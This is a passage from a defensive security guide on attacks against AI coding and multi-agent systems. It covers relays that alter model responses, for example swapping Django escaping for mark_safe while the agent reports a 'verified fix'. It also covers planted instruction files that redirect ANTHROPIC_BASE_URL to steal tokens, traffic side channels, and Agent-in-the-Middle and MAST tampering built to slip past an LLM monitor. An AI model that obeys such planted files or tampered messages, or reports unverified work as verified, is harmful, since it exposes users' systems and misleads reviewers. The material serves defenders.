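On APPS, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened behaviour, or all but one of about 312. The share falls to 72.6% when all problems are counted, including those for which the agent submitted no solution. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden checks are only a proxy for real-world security.

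The tests didn't detect the change because they checked whether the software worked, and it did. In one case the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a one-line bug in how Django combines pieces of text for a web page. The model's version kept a call to conditional_escape, which neutralises any code in text that users have submitted. The relay replaced it with mark_safe, which makes Django skip that step, so an attacker could store a script on the site that would run in other visitors' browsers. When the agent tested the altered code, all the unit tests passed with each of the five models, and the agent reported a verified fix.

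Luo and colleagues say that nothing developers routinely inspect, including the record of code changes, distinguished the altered runs from the honest ones. That seems a little strong. A reviewer who knows Django might well object to an escaping function that marks its input as safe, and the researchers say that a tool that inspects edits can catch some of the altered ones after tuning. But a reviewer can't tell from the record that the model wrote something else. Luo and colleagues also found that a relay can make its tampering hard to spot afterwards.

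Other kinds of agents are vulnerable too. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which gives agents ten professional roles, rewriting the model's response redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, against 42.6% for instructions injected into the prompt. Luo and colleagues caution that the two rates are not directly comparable, because only the injected instructions depend on the model following them. The gap therefore mainly shows that training a model to refuse bad instructions does little to protect its response on the way to the agent. The rate for rewritten responses still varied by model, from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. One plausible reason is that the task continues after the altered step, and the model can react to what it sees next.

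A relay can also change the request instead of the response, for instance by switching the pump's value from false to true before the model reads it. This attack worked in 98.9% of tasks on ASB, but in none of the APPS solutions that passed the tests. Neither changing requests nor changing responses is therefore reliably more dangerous.

### How a changed setting redirects an agent

An agent's traffic can pass through a relay that its team never chose. A coding agent reads its model's address from a setting often called the base URL, which in Claude Code is ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. If this setting points to an attacker's server, the agent connects there over TLS, finds a valid certificate for that server's name and sends its requests as usual, so the attacker doesn't need a position on the network.

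The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (2026) covers one such flaw, CVE-2026-21852, among several that the security company Check Point disclosed. An attacker could put a settings file with a new base URL in a code repository. When a user started Claude Code in that repository, it sent requests to that URL, possibly with the user's API key, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65, in January 2026.

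That fix doesn't help if the agent changes the setting itself in a folder the user already trusts. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, is about the instruction files that coding agents read when they start, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. A website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. Forever, which sells protection for agents, found one on a customer's computer, and nobody knew how it had got there.

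That file targeted Codex and didn't touch the model connection. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, it made Codex add a server called "project tools" to its machine-wide settings and then install a malicious package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that this worked in more than 90% of Forever's tests.

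The researchers then wrote a file of their own for Claude Code, and this one did redirect the model's traffic:

1. The user starts Claude Code in the folder, and the agent reads the file.
2. The file asks the agent to save a small settings change, which it presents as the company's internal gateway. Clubic identifies the setting as ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL.
3. Claude Code sends its requests to the researchers' server, each with the user's login token. The researchers replayed a captured token to Anthropic's service, which treated them as the user.
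4. The next time Claude Code starts in that folder, the server can answer in the model's place and tell the agent to run commands outside its sandbox, the restricted environment that normally contains them.

Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests, according to Help Net Security. In about a fifth, the researchers ran code within the same session, because the file also got the agent to start a helper that immediately connected through their server. Once the setting has changed, the attacker has more freedom than a router operator who has to keep customers satisfied, since the attacker's server doesn't need to forward anything to a real model.

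These rates come from a company with a product to sell. The company also created the file that redirected Claude Code, so the customer's case isn't evidence that attackers already use this version. The opportunity seems common, though, since Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder.

Forever also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. This is fair for the file but less so for the login token. A client could send the token only to the provider's own hosts and require a separate key for gateways. The attacker could then still pose as the model but could not take over the account.

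### A checklist for choosing, pinning or removing a relay

1. Find the relays already in use. Look for base URLs in environment variables, command lines and settings files, including those of agents that developers installed themselves. For Claude Code, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* passes on Forever's advice to check each project's .claude/settings.json for an endpoint or proxy that the user didn't set. For Codex, check .codex/config.toml in the user's home folder for unfamiliar servers. Compare the results with the connections each agent actually makes.

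2. Write down what each relay is for, and remove it if the reason no longer applies. A team that uses one provider loses little by connecting directly, and a direct connection removes the relay operator from the path altogether.

3. Do not use free public routers or marketplace resellers for an agent that can run commands, edit code or spend money. If a commercial relay is necessary, ask in writing whether it sends requests straight to the model's provider or through another relay, what it stores, and who can read that.

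4. Treat a relay you run yourself as sensitive software. Luo and colleagues cite an attack on LiteLLM, a relay package, in which the package itself contained malicious code. Install fixed, reviewed versions and limit who can change the configuration.

5. Ask whether the relay can prove what it does. In the design by Xie and colleagues, it runs in a protected area of the processor, and the hardware vouches for the program running there. Their prototype blocked all four malicious-router attacks they tried. The user still has to trust the hardware and the program it vouches for. Luo and colleagues' alternative, sign-c, has the provider sign the executable fields; the section on signing covers it.

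6. Pin the address. Keep the base URL in a settings file that the agent's account can't write to, and have the firewall allow model traffic only to approved hostnames. The firewall rule is the stronger of the two because it still works if someone persuades the agent to override the setting. For the same reason, don't start an agent in Downloads, and read any instruction file you didn't write before the agent does.

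7. Set an alert for changes. Security Arsenal (2026) publishes a rule for Windows that flags command lines containing ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, OPENAI_BASE_URL and similar names. Company gateways will set it off too, so the rule's notes recommend listing the approved hostnames and alerting on the rest. A change saved in a settings file need not appear on any command line, so use a second rule to watch the files.

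8. Give each relay its own key with a spending limit, and keep cloud credentials and wallet keys out of anything the agent reads. The relay sees every file the agent sends to the model.

9. Keep approval prompts and sandboxes on. A prompt shows the command that the runtime received, so a person can stop an absurd one, but it can't show that the model sent a different one. Have someone review security-sensitive code, or send the patch to a model over a direct connection.

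10. Plant canary credentials in test sessions from time to time. If someone uses one, stop using the relay. If nobody does, that says little, because some routers attack only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that run on the client's side, which the section on detecting false data covers.

11. When you remove a relay, revoke its key, delete its address from every machine and replace any secret that passed through it. If the redirection came from a planted file, assume that the attacker has the login token and replace that as well.

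## Estimating what an eavesdropper can learn from an encrypted stream

An eavesdropper between two TLS endpoints can record only the size, direction and time of each packet, whereas a relay can read everything it forwards, including credentials. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives internet providers, governments and other users of a coffee shop's Wi-Fi as examples of such eavesdroppers. If the traffic is streamed, the packet records can reveal a conversation's topic, some of its wording or the task an agent is working on.

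Encryption leaves this information visible for two reasons. Networks need addresses, packet lengths and timestamps to deliver data, as *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) points out. The ciphers that TLS normally uses also preserve length, apart from a constant overhead C:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

If the provider sends the whole response at once, an observer learns its total length. If the provider sends each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, the observer also learns the length of each token and the time between tokens.

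### From record sizes to token lengths

Suppose the model replies "The check is not clear" in five tokens, and the service adds 102 bytes to each. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found this overhead in traffic from the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A token's length includes the space before it.

| Token (hidden from the observer) | The | check | is | not | clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
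| Record size in bytes | 105 | 108 | 105 | 106 | 108 |
| Size minus 102 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

If the service had sent the reply whole, the observer would have seen one 124-byte record and learned only that the reply held 22 characters. Even an observer who knew the reply had five tokens would have had 5,985 possible sequences of token lengths to consider, one for each way to divide 22 characters among five tokens.

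Some services resend all the text so far with each new token. The records would then measure 105, 111, 114, 118 and 124 bytes, and the differences between consecutive records give the same lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), by Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky, described both cases and introduced the idea of using a language model to guess the words from their lengths.

The lengths alone don't determine the words. "The valve is now ready" produces the same five numbers but could lead an engineer to do the opposite. To choose between the two sentences, an attacker has to know which messages the application usually sends.

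APIs often put several tokens in one packet, which hides the length of each token. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API. Since packets with one token are about 266 bytes long, this one probably holds three. Subtracting 264 bytes of overhead for each token leaves 12 characters, but an eavesdropper can't tell from the packet's size how those characters are divided among the tokens.

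### NetEcho: reconstructing a conversation

NetEcho, published in October 2025, attempts to recover both the user's prompt and the model's response. Its observer extracts two traces from the traffic. Trace A is the number of tokens that arrive together. This varies because many systems draft several tokens at once and keep the ones that the model confirms, a technique called speculative decoding. Trace B is the length in characters of each token, or of each group when the tokens share a packet. The attack then has four steps:

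1. The attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer, sends it thousands of questions, and saves each conversation with its traffic.
2. A classifier estimates the topic of the victim's conversation, and a retrieval model finds saved conversations with similar traffic.
3. A language model on the attacker's machine writes a likely response, using those conversations as examples and choosing tokens that fit the victim's trace.
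4. A second model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the real application and keeps those whose traffic is closest to the victim's. The attack repeats steps 2 to 4 up to three times.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested six setups with medical questionnaires and legal clauses, each divided into ten topics. The similarity score below compares the recovered response with the real one character by character, and a score of 1 means the two are identical.

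| Application | Correct topic, medical / legal | Similarity of response, medical / legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98.2% / 92.9% | 0.45 / 0.90 |
| DeepSeek's API | 93.7% / 88.7% | 0.38 / 0.71 |
| GPT-4o's API | 73.0% / 80.7% | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | 92.0% / 89.2% | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Chatbot built on a self-hosted model | 91.6% / 89.6% | 0.48 / 0.94 |
| API of a self-hosted model | 87.4% / 85.6% | 0.33 / 0.72 |
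| For comparison: chance (topic), saved examples (similarity) | 10% / 10% | 0.32 / 0.42 |

The paper reports that NetEcho recovered 65% of responses and 80% of prompts in the medical data, and 80% of responses and 55% of prompts in the legal data. These percentages match the averages of three similarity scores, so a figure of 80% doesn't mean that the attacker could read 80% of the words. The figure for medical prompts is especially inflated. The saved examples already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning before the attack reconstructed anything, probably because one medical questionnaire looks much like another. The legal responses are better evidence of what an eavesdropper can learn, since the attack recovered nearly the exact wording in some setups.

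The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew which model the application used, had access to the same application, and had trained on material from the same datasets as the victims' conversations. The scores cover responses cut off at 300 tokens, and errors increased with length. Under these conditions, the attack cost $55 in API fees for 1,200 conversations and took about 150 hours on the researchers' own graphics processors. A contract assistant used throughout a law firm would meet these conditions fairly well, but a general assistant that people ask about anything would be harder to attack.

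The chatbots often leaked more than the APIs they were built on. GPT-4o's API grouped its tokens, but the chatbot's web framework split the groups and sent the tokens to the user one at a time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven kinds of deployment. They considered only the chatbots that large vendors host themselves, with both batching and padding, to be fully defended, but they did not attack those chatbots.

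### Finding one topic among thousands

Whisper Leak aims only to pick out conversations on one chosen topic. McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, used 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of responses from 28 models. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged).

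McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while finding 5 to 20% of the target conversations. That precision is less certain than it sounds, because even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms, compared with at most 0.2 correct detections, so fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

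### Recognising an agent's tools and tasks

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chatbot's because the agent stops to use tools. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and agents. A web search produced one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary. Image generation began with a text description, then a pause and then a large transfer. Running code remotely involved a long exchange in several steps. Their classifier distinguished five such behaviours with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents was in use with 86.7% accuracy.

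In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and bargaining. The researchers identified the task with about 86% accuracy from the traffic between the agents and their model, compared with 10% by chance. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% when the agents talked to each other directly and 78.0% when a central planner coordinated them. Those figures fell to 54.0% and 58.7% when the researchers ignored all size information. Padding every message to the same length would therefore only partly hide the task.

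These results come from a controlled setting in which all the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server and the classifier knew the ten possible tasks in advance. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on one way of organising the team and tested it on the other. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an observer also needs a capture point on the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider, and gets only a probabilistic answer.

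A maintenance agent may be easier to recognise than these averages suggest, because it sends much the same prompts every day. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) covers a similar case, in which an observer tries to identify a query from a set of 50 known prompts. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four speculative-decoding schemes when the model's output varied little. When the output was more random, accuracy fell to 24% for one scheme, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

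Running the model locally hides its traffic from an eavesdropper, but not the agent's visits to websites. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied this exposure in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. Research agents contacted 70 to 140 domains per task, enough for the researchers to recover over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure, using only the addresses visited and the times of the visits.

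An attacker can also make an agent easier to recognise. *SkillWatermark* (2026) does this through skills, the packages of instructions that users install to teach an agent a task. Certain wording in a skill gives its conversations a distinctive traffic pattern, although a single short exchange still reveals little. Auditing tools based on language models did not flag the altered skills as malicious.

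A team can estimate its exposure by recording the encrypted traffic from perhaps 50 runs of each routine task, training a simple classifier to identify the task from packet sizes and times, and testing it on runs that use new prompts. If the classifier does little better than chance, a casual observer will probably learn little too, although one with more data might learn more.

### What padding, batching and delay hide

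| Measure | What it hides | Cost | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The exact length of each token | A little bandwidth | Timing, number of messages, approximate total length |
| Equal-sized messages at a fixed rate | Most of the pattern within a stream | Considerable bandwidth and latency | When the stream starts and ends |
| Batching | Lengths and gaps within each batch | Text appears later and in jumps | Size and timing of each batch |
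| Dummy messages | Which messages are real | Typically 2 to 3 times the traffic | Part of the size and timing pattern |
| Random delay | Exact gaps | Added waiting time | Sizes and number of messages |

Random padding is the measure providers have most clearly adopted. After learning of the 2024 attack, Cloudflare added it for all customers of Workers AI, its service for running developers' models, and said it had seen no malicious use of the flaw. OpenAI includes a field of random characters in streamed events by default, according to its *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. Developers can turn it off to save bandwidth, so an audit should check the setting. Zhang, Wu and colleagues treated OpenAI's API as unpadded, so their results for GPT-4o may overstate what an observer could recover with the field enabled.

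The evidence on how well padding works is mixed. In NetEcho's simulations, padding made trace B useless, and trace A alone identified GPT-4o's topics no better than chance. But when McDonald and Bar Or measured Microsoft's padding on GPT-4o mini, their classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. One likely reason is that random padding obscures single tokens better than long responses. The total length grows in proportion to the number of tokens, n, while the random variation in the padding grows only with √n. Padding also leaves timing unchanged. McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current techniques.

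In simulations, sending tokens in batches of at least five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. GPT-4o mini was an exception, as the classifier's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 84.0% on it.

An unattended agent can often run without streaming, because nobody is reading the text as it appears and most runtimes wait for the complete command anyway. An eavesdropper can then see only the total length and duration of each response, although the sequence of calls still reveals something about the task.

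Dummy messages reduced the score for GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3%. In NetEcho's simulations, they usually had little effect until they made up a large share of the traffic.

There is less evidence on random delay. Pouryousef and colleagues mention it only as future work. It is likely to become less effective with repetition, because an observer who records the same routine many times can average out the delays. *Mirage* (2026) uses a more careful delay against a different attacker, another customer who measures response times to learn whether the service recently handled a similar prompt. It delays the whole stream, because if only the first token were delayed, later tokens would pile up behind it and could then arrive in a revealing burst. Nearly all responses then start as late as the slowest few percent of uncached ones. The gaps between tokens stay the same, so someone on the network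 could still observe them.

By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defences against Whisper Leak, according to McDonald and Bar Or. Other providers declined or did not reply. All published attack scores predate these changes, except those that test a defence.

### Choosing when to interfere

The observers in these studies only listen, but an attacker on the same path can also delay packets or cut the connection. Random cuts would mostly cause outages that someone would investigate. An attacker who recognises the maintenance agent's routine can instead cut the stream just when a correction to the pressure reading is due, so that the agent keeps the old reading and the engineers see one brief network fault.

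Traffic patterns can also help someone who has another means of attack. In the Oat++ attack, an attacker who could see the client's encrypted traffic would know when a request was outstanding and could send far fewer forgeries. On a network with hundreds of connections, traffic patterns could show which agent handles payments and is therefore worth attacking. A relay operator, who can read each message and tailor changes to it, doesn't need to infer any of this.

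Interfering at the right moment is harder than classifying a recording, because the attacker has to recognise the task while it is still running. Pouryousef and colleagues trained their classifier on complete runs. Early outgoing traffic was among its most informative features, so recognising a task partway through seems plausible, but they did not test this.

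## Judging the harm from altered messages and tool results

Much of what the maintenance agent reads isn't worth altering. The pump manual may be hundreds of pages long, but the agent needs only one number from it. The pressure check is a single word, yet changing it starts a pump. We can judge how much harm an alteration could do by tracing the altered value through the agent to the action it produces.

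### Tracing a changed field

1. Field: Choose a field that someone could change from a point on the map, and write down the value that would suit an attacker best.
2. Decision: Find what reads the field. It may be a condition in the user's instructions, an argument in a later tool call, or a summary that a person will read. Some fields feed into nothing.
3. Action: Work out what the agent does with the true value and what it does with the attacker's. If the two actions are the same, the change does no harm at this step, though it may do some later if the agent saves the value.
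4. Reversal: Ask who could undo the action, how, and how soon they would have to do it.

In the pressure check example, the field changes from false to true. The engineer said to restart the pump once the check is clear, so the agent restarts it instead of waiting. An operator can stop the pump again within seconds, but that won't repair a burst pipe. Other mistakes leave more time to fix them. For instance, the plant can usually cancel an order for the wrong part until the supplier ships it.

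### Inserted instructions and falsified data

An attacker can alter a message by adding an instruction or by changing a fact. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, call these prompt injection and data injection. They compare prompt injection to planting code in a program and data injection to feeding it malicious data. Their attacker poisons web pages and emails, but the same distinction applies to an attacker who alters messages in transit.

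An inserted instruction may change the agent's plan. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of recent news, and a hidden instruction in a web page makes the agent delete the user's files. The trace is then hard to limit, because the agent could take any action its tools allow. Data falsification leaves the plan intact but corrupts an argument or a conclusion, so the trace only has to cover decisions that used the changed field.

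Kim and colleagues divide data injection into unsafe data flow and unsafe control flow. In unsafe data flow, untrusted data ends up in a tool's arguments or in the final answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to find news about a supplier and email a summary to the purchasing team:

1. The agent searches the web and receives a story about the supplier's results.
2. A relay on the way changes a profit into a loss.
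3. The agent summarises the story and sends the email, with the loss in its body.

The agent searched, wrote a summary and emailed it, as the user had asked, and the email went to the right people. The attacker controlled only part of the text. The user can send a correction but can't take back what the team has already read or acted on.

In unsafe control flow, untrusted data determines the agent's next action because the user's request gives it that role. Kim and colleagues' example is a user who asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the attack takes place on the path, it could go like this:

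1. The agent fetches the genuine guide, which tells readers to download an installer and run it.
2. The attacker changes the download address on the way.
3. The agent downloads the attacker's program and runs it with the user's rights.

The user can reinstall the machine and replace its passwords, but can't retrieve files that the program has already sent out.

This resembles an inserted instruction, since the agent runs the attacker's command in both cases, but here the user told the agent to follow the guide. A model trained to ignore stray orders has little reason to refuse, because refusing would mean failing at the task.

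The pressure check fits neither category well. The altered value determines which branch of the engineer's plan the agent takes, but it doesn't become an argument and contains no steps to follow. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) has a closer category, judgment manipulation, in which content steers a decision without explicit instructions. It proposes requiring that a decision depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. However, an agent could meet that requirement and still restart the pump, because the pressure check is relevant to the task.

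### How often agents act on false data

In the ToolJack tests, Claude refused the attacker's commands but repeated the false information. Larger tests on newer models suggest that agents often accept false data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with tool results altered only in the content relevant to the answer. The table shows the average share of runs in which the agent used a plausible false result in its final answer, counting only runs in which it received that result.

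| Tool | Used the false result | Used it on questions the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The researchers also ran the web search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a subset of the questions. All four used the false result about half the time. Even when the false result was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the 14 models used it in 12.6% of runs.

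Some models passed on false results even when their reasoning mentioned a conflict. This happened with two Qwen models in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false calculation. Across web search and calculation, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false results warned the user.

Models accepted false search results more often for facts that change quickly. A pump's live pressure is an extreme case because a model can't know it in advance, so agents will probably accept nearly any reading that looks possible.

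Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, used a set-up closer to an attack on the path. A proxy let each tool run normally on the original data, then altered the result on its way to the agent. On 118 data-analysis tasks with a GPT model, the success rate fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, depending on the agent framework. In one example, a tool correctly found that store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, and the proxy changed B to A. Checking whether the amount is reasonable would miss this change, because the amount is still correct. The trace should therefore include names, units and dates as well as numbers.

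An agent can recover from a false result by checking again, but only if the second result is clean. In a separate test, Tao and Yin had an agent retry 24 tasks twice each after a false first result. It got all 48 retries right when the data was clean and none right when the relevant data was still corrupted. An attacker who stays on the path can usually alter the second result too, along with any label that marks it as reliable.

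### Dropped, delayed and replayed messages

An attacker can also cause harm without altering the content of any message. Suppose the contractor's agent notifies the maintenance agent when a technician starts or finishes work on pump 4, and the maintenance agent won't restart the pump while someone is working on it.

- Dropped: The attacker discards today's "work started" notice. The pressure check clears, and the agent restarts the pump with the technician beside it.
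- Delayed: The attacker holds the notice for ten minutes. It arrives intact, just after the restart.
- Replayed: The "work started" notice arrives on time, but the attacker then resends last Tuesday's "work finished". The agent concludes that the technician has left.

Every message the agent received in these cases was genuine. Someone on the network can cause the delay even if TLS is working, but only someone in a position such as the broker's can carry out the replay.

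Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied similar faults in teams of agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. The faults they studied were accidental, but a message lost by accident has the same effect as one dropped deliberately. Of 15,882 faults, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Some types of fault caused much more visible failures than others. The figures below cover failures with complete detection records.

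| Fault | Failures that gave no immediate sign |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Finished results lost or past their deadline | 0% |

The loss of a whole message was usually obvious at once because another agent was waiting for it. But nobody is waiting for the contractor's "work started" notice, so its loss could go undetected. It is therefore worth checking whether the loss of each message on the map would be detected.

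The figure for missing content needs some caution because a task could fail for incomplete supporting evidence even when the final answer was correct, as in the example Zhou and colleagues describe. Cutting a message short can still be dangerous. If "Work finished, guard still off" loses its last three words, the recipient may not know that the guard is off.

Delays can also grow as they pass through a team of agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) measured this in ChatDev, a multi-agent system that writes software. Delaying one message between agents lengthened the run by an average of 59.2 times the delay. The median was 6.6 times, so a few extreme runs account for much of the average.

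Sending the same information by a second route limited the damage more than changing the model did. Teams that also sent results straight to the deciding agent completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for the two arrangements without that route. On a matched set of cases, adding the route fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%. The second route helps against an attacker only if the attacker can't interfere with it too.

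### Altering the messages to one agent

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested how far an attacker can influence a team of agents by controlling what one of them receives. In their Agent-in-the-Middle attack, the attacker intercepts the messages to one victim agent. The attacker can't access any other agent, connection or tool, and knows the team's task but not its structure or its models. The attacker uses a language model to read the intercepted messages and write an instruction for the victim. After each exchange, the model judges how well the last instruction worked and writes a better one.

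The attacker inserts instructions into messages going to the victim agent rather than falsifying data. The victim then writes its own messages to the other agents, which spread the effect through the team. A signature on those messages would be valid because the victim did write them, so the protection has to cover the messages going to the victim.

He and colleagues built teams with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The tasks were multiple-choice biology and physics questions from the MMLU test and programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP collections. The attacker had two kinds of goal. One was denial of service, or getting the team to refuse the task. The other was a targeted behaviour, which on MMLU meant moving the answer four letters along the alphabet and in the programming tasks meant adding a function that scans the names of the user's files. The table gives the range of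 attack success rates across both frameworks.

| Team structure | Changed answer | Added function | Refused task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent reports to the next | 77.4–93.1% | 95.2–98.5% | 84.5–99.3% |
| Tree: pairs discuss and report upwards | 40.7–52.3% | 90.4–94.7% | 69.5–93.7% |
| Complete: every agent talks to every other | 43.9–72.6% | 92.4–96.3% | 74.8–97.1% |
| Random: connections vary by task | 40.8–61.2% | 73.1–82.6% | 63.8–96.3% |

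Success at the targeted behaviours ranged from 40.7% to 98.5%. Elsewhere, the paper swaps the Camel results for the tree and complete structures, so small differences between those two rows mean little.

Adding a function worked more often than changing an answer. He et al. suggest that the extra function doesn't interfere with what the code is supposed to do, so the other agents have less reason to object. A changed answer contradicts the agents' own reasoning. The change they tested was also unusually conspicuous, because the attack replaced B with F and MMLU questions only have options A to D. Changing B to C might have worked more often. For someone tracing harm, the riskiest changes may be those that leave the requested task working, such as the hidden flaws that a relay added to Django patches.

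The attack's success also depended on when the victim spoke. In AutoGen's complete structure, the attack changed 43.9% of the biology answers when the victim spoke second and 95.3% when it spoke third and last. The last speaker's message is probably harder for the other agents to correct.

The researchers then attacked two existing systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain without a monitoring or correction step, 75.7% to 100% of attacks succeeded. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of tasks through the chief technology officer and the programmer. He and colleagues found that ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, and that only the chief technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding.

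The agents ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced, so the percentages are evidence that the method can work but not good estimates for a team of agents built today.

### Tampering over several rounds

Agent-in-the-Middle relies on open persuasion, which a monitor can spot. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a subtler attack, MAST, which spreads the tampering over several rounds of conversation. The attacker's model chooses an overall goal and divides it into small steps. In each round, it picks an agent to target or leaves the messages alone. In one physics example, the model made small changes in two rounds and none in the third, but the agents still settled on a wrong answer because the earlier changes had affected their reasoning.

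MAST avoids notice by keeping each altered message close to the original in meaning and style. To measure stealth, the researchers had another language model check whether each message suited its sender, was relevant to the task, and contained anything malicious or unusual. A higher stealth score means the model flagged less.

| Attack, with agents running on Llama 3.1 70B | Success | Stealth score |
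|---|---|---|
| MAST | 71.8–95.3% | 67.5–82.6% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, targeted behaviour | 47.6–81.8% | 29.6–48.5% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, denial of service | 62.2–84.6% | 12.1–31.9% |

When the agents ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAST still succeeded in 63.1% to 86.3% of tests. The attacker's model needed training to plan over several rounds, and without that training it succeeded only about a third of the time.

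The success rates of the two methods aren't directly comparable. MAST can choose an achievable goal for each task and succeeds if that goal appears in the final output, whereas Agent-in-the-Middle has to reach a fixed goal. The stealth scores also don't measure how often the inspector flags honest messages, and an inspector that raises many false alarms would be hard to use.

A stealth score of 75% may also protect an attacker less than it suggests. If each altered message independently had a 75% chance of passing, three in a row would all pass only 42% of the time. A team that investigates every flag would have a fair chance of catching the attack, though perhaps only after the agents had acted.

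### What these experiments assume about access

Neither experiment shows how an attacker gets between the agents. He and colleagues assume that the attacker can intercept everything sent to the victim. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls some of the links and can monitor continuously over the long term. They also note that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly run inside one program or on one machine, where an outsider on the network has no message to intercept. The attacks become realistic when the agents run on different servers, particularly if their messages pass through a gateway or broker. *MIRROR* (2026), which replicates Agent-in-the-Middle (see the section on signing), is designed for that kind of deployment. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents' messages typically lack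 cryptographic authentication.

The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from tests of false reports. Yang, Song and colleagues had agents answer questions about long documents using another model's reading report. When the report contained a false claim, the agents adopted it in 94.7% of cases on average. An agent that can consult the document itself is better able to check such a claim. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tests both situations, with one coordinating agent that can search the records and another that has only a weaker agent's report.

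### A scale of consequence

The result of a trace can be placed on a five-level scale:

| Level | What happens if the agent acts on the altered message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It does what it would have done anyway | A wrong publication date on the pump manual |
| 1 | It gives someone false information that they will check before acting | A wrong pressure in a draft report |
| 2 | It takes a wrong action that the operator can fully reverse | An unnecessary inspection in the calendar |
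| 3 | It takes a wrong action that the operator can reverse only partly or at a cost | A payment to the wrong supplier |
| 4 | It causes serious harm that nobody can reverse | A restart while a technician is working on the pump |

The harm level is based on the worst value an attacker could plausibly send, and a missing or late message is scored the same way. The level rises by one if nobody is likely to notice the error in time to limit the harm, or if the agent saves the value or passes it to other agents. It falls by one only if the value is checked before the agent acts, against a source that the same attacker can't alter.

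An attacker could insert an instruction into any channel that carries free text, so the channel's score should reflect the worst action the agent can take without approval. The pump manual has few important fields, but its channel belongs at level 4 if the agent can restart pumps after reading it.

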